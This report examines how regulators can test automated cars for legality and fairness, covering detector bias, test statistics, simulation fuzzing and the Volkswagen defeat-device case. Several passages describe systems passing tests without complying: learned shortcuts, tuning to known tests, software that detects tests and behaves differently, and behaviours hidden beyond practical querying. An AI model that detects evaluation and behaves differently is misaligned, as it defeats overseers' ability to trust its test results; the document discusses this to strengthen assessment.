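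These safeguards only partly fit driving. An assessor could check the calibration of 1% estimates with several hundred rulings, but checking estimates of one in a million would take far more rulings than any court could issue. A car at 100 km/h can't wait for a human's answer, and stopping is not always a safe default. Koopman and Widen describe an automated car that made an emergency stop halfway through a left turn, in the path of an oncoming car, which then hit it.

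Bajgar and Horenovsky wrote mainly about future, more general AI systems. They think traditional safety engineering and changes to existing liability law could be enough for present-day products. They also think a simple formal constraint, such as a minimum distance from people, may sometimes protect a right well enough. For cars, their proposal is more useful as a definition than as a component to install. Under that definition, a developer's own model of rights is never the final authority.

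### Why one trip cannot show unequal risk

A court usually judges one event, but some rights concern how risk is distributed over many events. In a hypothetical city of a million people, 2,000 use wheelchairs. Automated cars replace human drivers, and total injuries fall by half.

| Group | People | Yearly injuries with human drivers | Yearly injuries with automated cars | Change in yearly risk per person |
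|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wheelchair users | 2,000 | 10 | 20 | 1 in 200 to 1 in 100 |
| Everyone else | 998,000 | 990 | 480 | About 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2,100 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 500 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2,000 |

Wheelchair users used to face about five times the risk of other residents, and now face about 21 times. The city's total doesn't show this because wheelchair users are such a small group.

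Suppose each wheelchair user crosses in front of a car 500 times a year, which makes a million encounters in all. The risk per encounter has risen from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 50,000. Almost every encounter still ends without injury, so an assessor who watches a thousand trips will probably see nothing wrong. A recording of a crash shows that the car hit someone, but not whether such crashes have become more common.

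The yearly totals are not conclusive either. If the risk had stayed the same and 30 injuries had been split randomly between two years, the second year would have had 20 or more of them about one time in twenty. An assessor would want several years of data, or data on warning signs that occur more often than injuries, such as late braking.

Koopman and Widen call this pattern risk transfer. They argue that the public is unlikely to accept a fleet that lowers total harm but raises it for an identifiable group, especially a vulnerable one such as children, road workers or people with limited mobility. In their most extreme example, deaths fall by half but every victim is a child getting on or off a school bus. They also cite a 2020 European Commission report, which recommended that no category of road user face more harm, even if total harm falls.

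The opposing view is that any net reduction in deaths is a reason to deploy the technology. In the invented city, going back to human drivers would spare 10 wheelchair users a year but injure 510 other people. This is a strong argument against banning the cars, but it does not justify leaving them as they are. If the manufacturer could reasonably remove the extra risk, for example by training the system on more images of wheelchair users or by slowing the cars near crossings, wheelchair users have a legitimate complaint however many other people benefit. An assessor should therefore find out whether the extra risk was avoidable and whether the manufacturer knew about it. Koopman and Widen rely largely on what the public will tolerate, which is a weaker basis for a right, because the public may tolerate harm to a small group.

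The German Ethics Commission, which the federal transport minister appointed, addressed both total harm and its distribution in its 2017 rules. It considered automated driving justifiable only if it promises less harm than human driving. For unavoidable accidents, it prohibited any distinction between people by age, gender, or physical or mental constitution, and it held that those who create traffic risks must not sacrifice uninvolved people. General programming to reduce the number of injuries could still be acceptable. Germany's 2021 law on autonomous driving adopted the ban on weighing lives by personal characteristics.

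The ban covers deliberate choices in a crash, and an assessor could look for such a choice in a hand-written planner. But nobody in the invented city programmed the cars to value wheelchair users less. The cars may detect them later than other people, so a search for a forbidden instruction would find nothing.

Cars also distribute risk in everyday driving, whenever they choose how much room to leave on each side. *An ethical trajectory planning algorithm for autonomous vehicles* (Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp, 2023) describes a planner that makes this distribution explicit. For each path, the planner considers the total risk, the risk to the worst-off person, and how equally the risk is shared.

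Suppose a car can either pass close to a cyclist or move towards the centre of the road. The close pass carries an injury risk of 4 in a million for the cyclist and 1 in a million for an oncoming driver, while moving over carries a risk of 3 in a million for each. The close pass has the lower total risk, 5 in a million against 6, but moving over reduces the highest risk either person faces from 4 in a million to 3. With an end-to-end system, an assessor would have to infer from many manoeuvres how it weighs total risk against the highest individual risk. Even a fair planner will treat the close pass as harmless to the cyclist if the car fails to detect her.

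### Do detectors miss some people more often?

Researchers have tested this on open pedestrian detectors, programs that find people in camera images. Human annotators draw a box around each person, and the program is counted as detecting that person if its own box overlaps theirs enough, usually by at least half. The miss rate is the share of people the program fails to detect.

*Age and gender bias in pedestrian detection algorithms* (2019) found that the detectors of the time were clearly worse at detecting children. *Predictive Inequity in Object Detection* (2019) tested whether detectors recognise people with different skin tones equally well, using pedestrians who were close to the car and mostly unobstructed.

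*Dark-Skin Individuals Are at More Risk on the Street* (Li, Sarro and colleagues, 2023) later reported a larger test of eight detectors on 8,311 images from four collections of street scenes. Two annotators labelled people by age and gender, and one collection already had skin-tone labels. On average, the detectors missed 46.6% of children and 26.9% of adults. In a revised version of the paper, the figures were 43.9% and 23.8%, so the gap stayed at about 20 percentage points. Every detector did worse on children in every collection, and the difference was statistically significant in 30 of the 32 combinations. The result is therefore fairly robust, although the images contained only 591 labelled children.

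Detectors probably miss more children because children take up less of the image and small objects are harder to detect. This does not excuse the gap, since children need protection at least as much as adults. Better detectors did not remove it. In the first version, the detector with the lowest miss rate for adults missed 28% of children and 7% of adults, while the least accurate detector missed 61% of children and 45% of adults. An assessor should therefore ask for the miss rate of each group, not just overall accuracy.

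The evidence on skin tone is much weaker than the original title suggests. The first version reported that the detectors missed dark-skinned people 7.5 percentage points more often than light-skinned people on average. Almost all of this gap came from two detectors, which missed 39% of dark-skinned people but only 8% and 11% of light-skinned people. For the other six, the average difference was about 0.2 points. In the revised version, *Bias Behind the Wheel*, the overall gap was 0.44 points and not statistically significant.

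More recent work has tested other characteristics and does not directly replicate these results. *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues, 2025) tested eight detectors on images of 194,909 pedestrians from 31 European cities. A program sorted the pedestrians by posture, the direction they faced and which joints were hidden. The detectors tended to miss people whose legs were parallel, whose arms were straight or who were side-on to the camera. The last is worrying because people crossing the road usually appear side-on.

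Hidden legs and feet caused more misses than a hidden head or upper body. The best detector, Cascade R-CNN, missed about 8% of people overall at a medium setting, and a hidden left ankle raised its miss rate by about 9 percentage points. Neither team had labels for wheelchair users, but a wheelchair also changes the outline of a person's lower body, so these results are a reason to test wheelchair users separately.

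The "medium setting" is how confident the program must be before it reports a person. At the lowest setting, Cascade R-CNN missed 1.2% of people, and at the highest it missed 10.8%. Another detector, ALFNet, missed 7% at the lowest and 61% at the highest. But a low setting produces more false alarms, which can make a car brake unnecessarily. An assessor therefore learns little from a developer's miss rate without knowing which setting the car uses on the road.

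All these tests used single images and openly available detectors. A car's cameras capture a person in many successive images, and the car may also have radar or lidar, which measures distance with lasers, so missing a child in one image does not mean the car will hit the child. A more useful measure for a real car would be the distance at which it first detects people in each group. At 50 km/h, a car that detects children half a second later than adults has 7 m less to stop.

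### Unequal yielding

A car could detect all pedestrians equally well and still yield to some more often than others. Yoldas and colleagues tested for this in general-purpose language models, which some researchers now use to make driving decisions. They took 3,157 written descriptions of real street scenes in which a pedestrian was about to cross, added a phrase about the person, such as "female" or "blind", and asked the models whether the car should stop. Since the rest of each description stayed the same, any consistent difference in the answers had to come from the phrase.

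Qwen-3, a small open model, chose to stop in 92% of cases when the description gave no gender, but in only 61% when the pedestrian was female. For pedestrians described as paralysed, it chose to stop in 10% of cases. This result is hard to interpret, because the description might imply that the person is not about to walk into the road. The differences were much smaller for other models. Llama-3.1 stopped for 95% of paralysed pedestrians and at least 99.6% of those with other disabilities, while most differences for GPT-4o were not statistically significant.

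The researchers could not run the same test with photographs, because no two photographs differ only in who is crossing. Instead, they asked models that process images to guess each person's characteristics and, separately, whether the car should stop. One model, Qwen-2.5-VL, chose to stop for 7% of the people it classified as fair-skinned and for none of those it classified as dark-skinned. This is weaker evidence, because the scenes may have differed in other ways and the model almost never stopped for anyone. The researchers had to leave GPT-4o out of this test for discrimination because its safeguard against profiling people made it refuse to guess their characteristics.

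Most of these models were small enough to run on a vehicle's own computer, but none was driving a car, so the results do not show that any robotaxi discriminates. The method is still useful to an assessor because it does not require access to a model's weights. Running the same comparison in a simulator, with identical traffic and a different pedestrian, would test the car's whole driving system.

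### How far the EU AI Act reaches

The EU's AI Act aims partly to protect fundamental rights, but it does not directly require such tests for cars that need type approval. Article 2(2) of the Act as adopted in 2024 exempts AI systems that fall under the EU's vehicle approval regulations from most of its provisions. Instead, the Commission must take the Act's requirements for high-risk AI into account when it writes new technical rules for vehicles. Fernández Llorca and colleagues described the same indirect route in the 2021 proposal for the Act. The high-risk requirements cover risk management, data governance, record-keeping, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Data governance includes checking training data for biases that could lead to discrimination, so a future vehicle rule could require miss rates for children or wheelchair users.

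The Act's most explicit duties on fundamental rights would not apply to cars by this route. Certain organisations must assess the effect on fundamental rights before they use high-risk AI, but only for a separate list of uses, such as credit scoring and access to public benefits. The Act's right to an explanation of individual decisions depends on the same list. A pedestrian injured by an automated car therefore cannot use that right to demand an explanation from the manufacturer, and has to rely on data protection, liability and procedural law instead.

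Future vehicle rules would also have to settle which parts of a car count as safety components. Fernández Llorca and colleagues point out that in a lift, the term refers to devices such as door locks and overspeed limiters, which the lift could move without. In an automated car, almost every component that matters for safety, including perception and planning, is also needed for driving. If the Commission adopted the narrow definition used for lifts, the software that decides whether to stop for a pedestrian could fall outside the rules.

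## What a clean test record can and cannot prove

If a car completes, without a violation, every test of the rules and rights a regulator has chosen, how much this proves depends first on how many encounters the tests contained.

### The arithmetic of zero violations

Let the violation rate *p* be the chance that the car breaks a given rule in one encounter. The car then complies in one encounter with probability 1 − *p*, and in all of *n* independent encounters with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A car with a violation rate of 1% therefore has about a 5% chance of a perfect record over 300 encounters.

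By convention, statisticians rule out a rate if it would produce a clean record less than 5% of the time. Solving (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 gives the highest rate that remains possible, known as the 95% upper bound:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. With 95% confidence, 300 encounters without a violation therefore rule out only violation rates above 1%. A car that never breaks the rule would produce this record, but so could one that breaks it on average once in 150 encounters.

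In a large fleet, even a low violation rate can mean frequent violations. If 10,000 robotaxis each drive 200 miles a day and meet a stopped school bus once every 2,000 miles, the fleet has 1,000 such encounters a day.

| Clean encounters in testing | Highest violation rate still possible | Violations the fleet could still commit |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 95 a day |
| 300 | 1% | 10 a day |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1 a day |
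| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1 every ten days |

A single violation during testing raises the upper bound on the violation rate from about 3/*n* to about 4.7/*n*, so the developer would need roughly 470 encounters instead of 300 to rule out rates above 1%. The developer may be tempted to fix something small, start again and report only the clean run. A car with a true rate of 1% has a better than even chance of at least one clean run in 14 attempts at the 300-encounter test. An assessor therefore needs to see every run, including abandoned ones.

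### From miles to encounters

The best-known version of this argument is *Driving to Safety* (2016), in which Kalra and Paddock of RAND, an American research organisation, applied the same formula to deaths, with miles in place of encounters. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that automated cars did no worse, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

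Measuring a fleet's death rate takes far more driving than showing that the rate is below a limit. If the fleet's rate matched that of human drivers, estimating it to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles, during which about 96 deaths would be expected. The same hundred cars would need 400 years to drive that far. Google's self-driving project, which later became Waymo, had driven about 1.3 million miles when Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove their cars safe by test-driving alone.

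Bishop (2016), in *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take*, replied that crashes might be a better measure than deaths, since seat belts and airbags would protect people in driverless cars too. He estimated from RAND's graph that about a million miles would be enough, or 10,000 miles each for a hundred cars. That is about right for a fleet with no crashes, but Google's cars had already been in 11, most of them minor.

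Fleets have since grown enough to change the conclusion about deaths. Waymo's 200 million driverless miles are about 150 times the Google total. If nobody had died in a crash over that distance, the upper bound would be 1.5 deaths per 100 million miles, still slightly above the human figure of 1.09. The imaginary fleet of 10,000 cars would cover 275 million miles in under five months. But Kalra and Paddock asked what developers could prove before selling cars to the public, and Waymo drove most of its miles when the public was already exposed to the risk. Tesla's much larger total doesn't prove that its system is safe without supervision, because customers were supervising it and could prevent crashes.

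High mileage is much weaker evidence of compliance with rules that rarely apply. Suppose a car meets a police officer waving traffic through a red light once every million miles. It would have only 200 such encounters in 200 million miles, so even a perfect record could not rule out a violation rate of 1.5%. If the car meets a stopped school bus every 2,000 miles, the same distance would give 100,000 encounters and an upper bound of 0.003%. Even that bound holds only if someone checked every encounter, and it doubles if the checks catch only half of all violations.

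### When the assumptions fail

The formula assumes that encounters are independent, meaning that the result of one doesn't help predict the next, but test encounters rarely are. If a car drives past the same ten bus stops 30 times each, and always does the same thing at a given stop, its 300 encounters count as only ten. The upper bound is then 26%, not 1%. In practice, light and traffic vary between visits, so the right figure lies between the two. An assessor can lower the bound by testing in more places instead of repeating tests in the same ones.

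The formula also assumes that the tests resemble the driving that follows. Suppose a car always stops for school buses in daylight but fails one time in ten at dusk. If all 300 tests take place in daylight, the record will be perfect, but if a fifth of real encounters occur at dusk, the fleet's violation rate will be 2%, twice the upper bound the formula gives. Testing each condition separately avoids this, but ruling out rates above 1% in each of ten conditions takes 3,000 clean encounters, and the assessor has to think of the conditions first.

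Test results from before a software update may not apply after it. In a hand-written program, an engineer can sometimes show that a change to lane-keeping leaves the school-bus code untouched. Retraining a neural network gives no such assurance, because the two tasks may share weights. If the developer releases a new version every 20 million miles, each version encounters the police officer in the earlier example only 20 times. Without other evidence, zero violations in 20 encounters is consistent with a violation rate as high as 14%, at 95% confidence.

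Some evidence from earlier versions should still count, because most updates probably leave most behaviour unchanged. But the developer should have to show that this is true of each update, for example by running the new software on old encounters. Approval rules for updates determine how much of that work is compulsory.

### Getting more from fewer tests

According to GlobalSpec, RAND's report suggested supplementing road mileage with accelerated testing, simulators and scenario tests. Accelerated testing leaves out the uneventful driving between encounters. A car that meets a stopped school bus every 2,000 miles would need 600,000 miles to meet 300, while a crew with a bus and a test track could stage 300 encounters in a week or two. The bound on the failure rate is still 1%, but it applies only to encounters like the staged ones. The method also assumes that the skipped miles don't affect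 how the car handles an encounter, which would be wrong if dirt builds up on a camera during a long shift.

Importance sampling makes difficult encounters more common in the test than on the road. To correct for this, it weights each encounter by its share of real driving divided by its share of the test. The estimated violation rate is the sum of the weights of the encounters with a violation, divided by the total number of encounters tested.

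Suppose a lorry partly hides the bus in one real encounter out of 1,000. A tester simulates 1,000 encounters and partly hides the bus in half of them. Each hidden-bus encounter has a weight of 0.001/0.5, or 0.002, and each ordinary one a weight of about 2. If the car breaks the rule in ten hidden-bus encounters and no ordinary ones, the estimated rate is 10 × 0.002/1,000, or 2 in 100,000. At that rate, the tester would have to watch about 500,000 encounters on the road to see ten such violations.

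This saving depends on the tester knowing which kinds of encounter produce violations. One violation in an ordinary encounter would add 2/1,000 to the estimate, making it about a hundred times higher. With 500 clean ordinary encounters, the tester can rule out only violation rates above 0.6% in such encounters, which make up nearly all real ones. An assessor should therefore not accept 2 in 100,000 as an upper bound without a separate reason to trust the car in ordinary encounters. Such a reason is hard to find for learned systems, because they may fail in situations that look easy to a human.

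The weights also have to be right. If lorries actually hide one bus in 200, the true rate is five times the estimate. Simulated camera images must affect the software the way real ones would, and no formula can guarantee that.

### Four ways to pass without complying

Better sampling narrows the gap between how a system behaves in tests and on the road, but the gap can have several causes. *Ethics-Based Auditing to Develop Trustworthy AI* (Mökander and Floridi, 2021) lists both tests that do not indicate real-world behaviour and adversarial behaviour by those being audited among the constraints on AI audits. For driving systems, it helps to separate four cases.

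The simplest reason a car with a clean test record can still fail is that it meets a situation nobody tested. For example, nobody tested the car at dusk, and it fails then. The developer may not have known about the fault either, and testing at dusk will reveal it.

A learned shortcut is hard to find because the car fails in a situation that the assessor believes the tests covered. During training and testing, other drivers usually stop for a school bus too, so a model could learn to stop when the cars around it stop, regardless of the bus. It would pass tests in which other cars stop, but drive past a stopped bus on an otherwise empty road. To expose the shortcut, the assessor has to separate things that normally occur together, for instance by staging one test with a stopped bus and no other cars, and another with stopped cars and no bus.

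A developer can also tune the system to a known test, as in the earlier example of the standard test dummies. Engineers who see the results every week and keep the changes that improve them will gradually do this even without meaning to. Besides varying the tests, assessors can keep some secret, but a secret test loses some of its value each time the developer learns the result.

In deliberate test detection, the software recognises that it is being tested and behaves differently. A wider range of tests may not help, because the software can comply in all of them.

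Checking a random sample of real encounters from ordinary service would give an assessor a good defence against the first three problems. The sample would include dusk and empty roads as often as they occur in service, and the developer could not tune the system to the encounters because nobody would have chosen them in advance. Test detection would still be a problem if the car could tell which journeys the assessor was going to check.

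### How road measurements exposed Volkswagen

The best-known example of test detection in cars concerns exhaust emissions. The United States certification test for diesel cars measured emissions in a laboratory while a driver followed a prescribed speed profile with the car on rollers. Thompson, Carder and colleagues drove three diesel cars fitted with portable instruments on ordinary roads in California for *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (2014). Slides from West Virginia University (2019), where the team worked, identify the cars as a Volkswagen Jetta, a Volkswagen Passat and a BMW X5, and put the project award at about $69,000.

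On five routes covering cities, motorways and mountains, the Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides (NOx), and the Passat 5 to 20 times. The BMW met the limit everywhere except on the mountain route. But in the laboratory of the California Air Resources Board (CARB), the state's air-quality regulator, both Volkswagens were well below the limit. Cold engines could not explain the difference, because the road tests started with warm ones. The Passat also met the limit on flat motorway at a steady speed, so a short drive under those conditions would not have revealed its excess emissions.

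The measurements revealed a discrepancy but not its cause, and Thompson and colleagues limited their conclusions to the three cars. The regulators had the power to demand an explanation. Volkswagen first blamed a software problem and said a voluntary recall would fix it, according to Yacobucci's *EPA's In-Use Emissions Testing and Volkswagen's "Defeat Devices"* (2015). In September 2015, Volkswagen admitted that the cars contained defeat devices, software that turned on the full emissions controls only during official tests. CARB's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations* reports that the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted NOx in normal driving. *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*, from the US Environmental Protection Agency, reports that about 590,000 vehicles in the United States were involved and that Volkswagen agreed to plead guilty to three felony counts.

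Official checks had missed all this for years. Manufacturers had to test cars already in use, and the EPA tested a few dozen vehicles a year in its laboratory, but Yacobucci notes that neither programme had indicated a problem. European approval testing had not uncovered it either. More tests of the same kind would not have helped, because the software was written to pass them.

The regulators responded by making their tests less predictable. A week after accusing Volkswagen, the EPA wrote to manufacturers that it might test any vehicle under conditions that drivers could reasonably expect in normal use (Bunker, 2015, *EPA Conducted Confirmatory Testing*). CARB used a new screening method alongside the standard cycles on Volkswagen's larger 3.0-litre diesels and found evidence of defeat devices there too (CARB, 2015, *Air Resources Board notifies Volkswagen about additional diesel engine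 violations*).

The Volkswagen emissions case is a strong argument for independently measuring driving software on the road, but the method will be harder to apply. The Volkswagens exceeded the emissions limit during most of their driving, and an instrument could record this second by second, so testing two cars was enough to raise concern. If a driving system broke a rule in 1% of real encounters and never in tests, a team with two cars would need to observe about 300 real encounters to have a 95% chance of seeing even one violation.

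### Small departures from the official test

Researchers have since drawn on the Volkswagen case to develop a formal test for software doping, their term for functions that a manufacturer hides in software against the interests of its users or of society. *Facets of Software Doping* (2018) points out that if a simple definition of "clean" covers only the official test, an emissions controller can satisfy it even when programmed to cheat everywhere else. A useful definition must therefore also cover behavior outside the test.

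D'Argenio, Barthe and colleagues (2017), in *Is your software on dope?*, proposed such definitions, including one called robust cleanness. It needs a standard input (here the official speed profile), a way to measure how far another drive departs from it, and two limits. Software is robustly clean if, whenever the input stays within the first limit of the standard, the output stays within the second limit of the standard output. For a simple system that always gives the same output for the same input, this means:

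if distance(input, standard input) ≤ κᵢ throughout, then distance(output, standard output) ≤ κₒ

In *Doping Tests for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019), Biewer, D'Argenio and Hermanns applied the definition to a Nissan van with a Renault diesel engine. They allowed the speed to differ from the official cycle by up to 15 km/h and the NOx emissions by up to 180 mg/km. On the official cycle, the van emitted 180 mg/km of NOx. With harder acceleration in some places, it emitted 204 mg/km, which is within the allowed difference. They then made the target speed rise and fall gently by up to 5 km/h around the official value. NOx emissions rose to 584 mg/km, although the van produced slightly less carbon dioxide than before.

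The van clearly failed this test, but the result doesn't prove intent. The researchers chose the limits themselves, and their reading on the official cycle did not match the van's data sheet, probably because they lacked the manufacturer's calibration. A pass would not have proved the software clean either, because testers can try only some of the possible variations.

It is therefore important to choose promising variations, especially since each one takes time to test on a real car. In *Software Doping Analysis for Human Oversight*, Biewer, Baum and colleagues (2023) automated the choice. They recorded road trips in two Audi diesels, built a simple model that predicts NOx from speed and acceleration, and had a program search up to 3,000 variations of the official cycle for the worst one. For the older Audi, the model predicted 86 mg/km on the official cycle and 182 on the worst variation,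 an increase of 96 when only 88 was allowed. For the newer one, predicted emissions rose only from 9 to 11. The researchers left testing these predictions on a real car for later work. If the car behaved differently, they would use the new data to improve the model and search again.

An assessor could use the same idea on a driving system. The standard input might be an official test in which a dummy steps into the road 30 m ahead, and the assessor might vary it by moving the dummy half a metre, changing its coat or adding light rain. If the car normally stops 5 m short of the dummy but hits it when the coat is green, something is wrong. The comparison does not depend on anyone's intentions, so it works whether the cause is a shortcut, tuning or deliberate cheating.

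The difficult part is deciding which changes count as small. Speeds are easy to compare, but two camera images can differ by only a few pixels and show a red light in one and a green light in the other, so the car should behave very differently. The assessor has to define "small" so that no small change alters the car's legal duties, and this again takes formalised rules or human judgement.

Varying an official test also leaves most driving situations untested. Software that recognised a test track from its satellite position could behave well in every variation staged there and badly elsewhere, so the assessor would have to change the location too. Theoretical work shows that a developer can also hide some behaviours in a model so well that no practical amount of querying will find them.

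## Controlled tests in simulators, on tracks and on roads

A developer may be able to hide a behaviour from every test, but ordinary failures are much easier to find. To find them, controlled tests put the car in situations where breaking a rule is easier than following it, because a car that drives slowly along empty roads will commit few offences even if its software takes no account of traffic law.

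### Giving the car a reason to break the rule

A test of legality starts with one rule. *TrafficSignBench* (Smirnova, Zinkovich and colleagues, 2026) contains simulated tests for 34 traffic signs, set on sections of a real map of Moscow. In tests of signs that close a road, two routes lead to the destination and the sign closes the shorter one. In tests of priority signs, a line of cars waits on the main road and sets off as the test car approaches, so that they meet at the junction. Random traffic would rarely produce such conflicts, and a randomly placed speed limit might match the speed the car would drive at anyway.

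The researchers then made ten versions of each map by changing the starting lane, route length, initial speed, amount of traffic and behaviour of other drivers. With 20 test maps, each type of scenario has 200 tests. By the 3/*n* rule, 200 tests without a violation rule out violation rates above 1.5%. If the car does the same thing in all ten versions of a map, they rule out only rates above 14%.

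### What counts as a pass

Smirnova and colleagues count a test as passed only if the car obeys the sign and reaches its destination, because a car that crashes before a junction has not disobeyed the sign there. One system obeyed a particular routing sign in every test but passed only 36% of them, because it often crashed or left the road. An assessor should see both figures to tell whether a system fails because it disobeys signs or because it can't complete the route.

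Scores that combine legality with other aims are less useful. The Carla Leaderboard, a public ranking of research systems in the Carla simulator, starts from the percentage of the route a car completes. It multiplies this by 0.7 for each red light the car runs and by 0.8 for each stop sign it runs, according to Li and colleagues' study of four end-to-end autopilots. A car that runs one red light but finishes its route scores 70, which is higher than the 60 given to a car that obeys every light but completes only 60% of its route. A regulator needs to know how many red lights each car met and how many it ran.

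The criterion must also account for cars that had no lawful option. *LawBreaker* (Sun, Poskitt and colleagues, 2022) defines checks for 24 Chinese traffic laws, one of which lets cars continue on yellow only if they have already crossed the stop line. The check for this law requires a car within 3.5 m of the line to come almost to a halt within three time steps. But a car at 50 km/h needs about 12 m to stop, even with hard braking. If the light turns yellow when the car is 3 m from the line, the car fails whatever it does. The check follows the wording of the law, which mentions no exception for cars too close to stop, but a failure of this kind provides no evidence about the driving software.

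### Searching for violations automatically

People can write only so many scenarios by hand, so Sun and colleagues automated the work with a technique called fuzzing. Their program generates a scene, lets the software drive through it in a simulator, measures how close the car came to breaking a rule, and uses the result to generate the next scene. They tested Apollo, open-source driving software from the Chinese company Baidu, and it broke 14 of the 24 laws. In one test, the car hesitated at a yellow light for so long that it crossed on red. The search also produced 173 test cases that ended in accidents.

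Later programs search more effectively. In *ROMAN*, Chi, Wu and colleagues (2026) made Apollo violate all 81 clauses of Chinese traffic law that they tested. In *LLM-Based Semantic Modeling and Cooperative Evolutionary Fuzzing for Traffic Violation Scenario Generation*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) chose ten Chinese and American rules, and their program made Apollo 7.0 break all of them, taking an average of 5.1 minutes per rule on one desktop computer. This average slightly understates the time needed, because the program works on similar rules together and the researchers timed each rule only from when Apollo broke the previous one.

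The program uses a simple measure of temptation. It works out which parts of the road the car can reach, and calculates the share of that area where the car would be breaking the rule:

score = (reachable area where the car would break the rule) / (total reachable area)

Suppose the car can reach 200 m² of road, and 50 m² of this is a crossing with a pedestrian on it, so the score is 0.25. The program then raises the score by putting other vehicles in the lawful area or speeding up a vehicle that blocks the way to the crossing. If the score reaches 1, every place the car can go is unlawful, and even a perfect driver would fail. An assessor who uses such a program must therefore check that each failure it finds was avoidable.

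A search that finds no violations is weak evidence that the car obeys the law. Liu and colleagues gave six older search programs three hours each on the same ten rules. VioHawk, the best of them, found violations of nine rules, but LawBreaker found violations of only two. An assessor who relied on LawBreaker would have found no violations of the other eight rules, although the newer program found violations of all eight. The results also depend on the set-up. In Chi and colleagues' tests, which used a different simulator, LawBreaker missed only 8 of 81 clauses on the type of road where it did worst against the new program.

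A search also does not measure how often violations occur in ordinary traffic, since it looks for the worst scenes it can find. Chi and colleagues partly address this by weighting each violation. A language model rates the violation's severity and frequency from 0 to 4, and the program multiplies the two ratings and divides by 4. A panel that included a senior traffic police officer reviewed the weights. The weights direct the search towards violations that matter, but the frequency ratings do not give the rate of violations per encounter.

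Tests can also include several automated cars that affect one another. *Automatic Testing of Interacting Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes a search for such scenes. The search found more speeding and red-light violations in Apollo than DoppelTest, an earlier program, did. These scenes will become more relevant as more robotaxis running the same software drive in cities.

### Four autopilots in tests they could have passed

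Li and colleagues avoided unfair tests by calculating in advance whether the car had a safe and lawful option. They built on *Rigorous Simulation-based Testing for Autonomous Driving Systems* (Li, Sifakis and colleagues, 2024), which tested four modular autopilots. For each end-to-end system, they first measured its braking distance from a given speed and how quickly it accelerates. They then placed the car near the point where it must choose between stopping and going.

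In these tests, traffic lights stay yellow for three seconds, and then all directions stay red for two. A car that continues on yellow must enter the junction within three seconds and leave it within five. The junction is 20 m long, and Transfuser, one of the four systems, never exceeds 4 m/s. It needs at least five seconds to cross, plus the time to reach the junction or pick up speed, so it can only obey the law by stopping, which it did in every test.

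The other systems did much worse in some situations. In some tests, InterFuser started from a standstill at a give-way sign, where it could have waited. In all 375 runs in which the other car started within 15 m of the junction, InterFuser crashed, blocked the junction or drove in while the other car was there. LMDrive failed all 150 of its runs at traffic lights. From a standstill, it blocked the junction or was still in it when the crossing traffic got a green light. When it approached at 4 m/s, it turned right instead of following its route straight ahead.

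| Situation | Four end-to-end systems | Four modular systems |
|---|---|---|
| Merging | All could wait or merge safely, but two sometimes left the road | All could wait or merge safely, and none left the road |
| Changing lanes | Three were too cautious to change lanes even when it was safe | One was too cautious |
| Give-way junction | None could wait safely | Three could wait safely |
| Traffic lights | One always stopped, two never stopped, one failed throughout | Three could stop or cross safely |

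Li and colleagues conclude that the two designs have comparable overall failure rates, but the table shows worse results for the end-to-end systems, particularly at junctions, where traffic law matters most. However, four systems of each kind is a small sample, and one of the modular systems also failed at traffic lights.

The traffic-light results could mislead an assessor. InterFuser and MILE, the fourth system, usually got through the junction in time after the light turned yellow, but they may have passed this difficult test only because they responded too little to the lights, since both would also drive through a red light. The Leaderboard's longer, more ordinary drives exposed the problem directly, with MILE running up to 1.71 red lights per kilometre and LMDrive up to 2.89. However, an assessor needs both kinds of test, because the Leaderboard found no crashes at merges for three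 of the four systems, while the critical tests found them for all four.

Passing a hard test did not guarantee passing an easier one either. Each of the four systems failed at least one test after passing a harder version of it. Among the modular systems, only Apollo did this. An assessor therefore has to test these systems on easy cases as well, although engineers often test a machine at its limits and assume that it will work within them.

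### What a simulator leaves out

Even a fair test can give a misleading result if the simulator is unrealistic. Li and colleagues found that the Carla simulator can produce different sensor data for the same situation, so they ran every test five times. In one merging test, InterFuser merged safely twice, waited safely once and crashed twice.

The simulated drivers may also be at fault. Background vehicles caused 25 of the 104 crashes in the Leaderboard's normal traffic, but the ranking penalised the car under test for those too. Transfuser caused 37 of the remaining 79 crashes and each of the other systems caused 14, yet Transfuser still ranked second.

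Some simulators leave out perception. In the tests by Smirnova and colleagues, a system that uses signs receives them as data, so a car that could not read a snow-covered sign would still pass. Carla simulates camera images, but the four autopilots tested in it drove no faster than 23 km/h. Li and colleagues warn that such low speeds can hide faults that appear only at higher speeds.

An assessor can check a simulator's credibility one aspect at a time. Smirnova and colleagues compared the speeds and density of their simulated traffic with recordings of real driving, measuring the largest gap between the simulated and real cumulative distributions. If 60% of real cars but only 50% of simulated cars drive below 30 km/h, and the gap is no wider at any other speed, the result is 0.1. A small gap in this measure means that the simulated traffic has realistic speeds, but simulated drivers may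 still brake or give way differently from real people.

A more demanding check is to run the same tests on a track and in the simulator and compare what the car does. The sample has to include tests the car fails. If the car fails 10 of 100 track tests and the simulator predicts a pass every time, the two agree in 90% of cases even though the simulator has missed every failure. A simulator that also predicted most of the failures would give an assessor some reason to trust it in similar situations. Agreement on dry roads in daylight would still be weak evidence that the simulator is accurate for rain at night.

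Track tests use the car's real sensors, brakes and tyres, but the pedestrians are dummies, and a crew has to reset the scene after every run. The Dutch assessment of Tesla's system included over 1,000 runs, while Smirnova and colleagues' benchmark contains 5,800 simulated tests, which a developer can repeat for every software update.

### Twenty research systems among virtual traffic

Testers can also put a real car on a real road among virtual vehicles and pedestrians. Jian and colleagues did this at a national competition in China with 20 automated driving systems from research institutions. They designed 15 urban scenarios based on real places where human drivers often break the law. The scenarios combined road markings with virtual vehicles that a trigger set in motion at the right moment.

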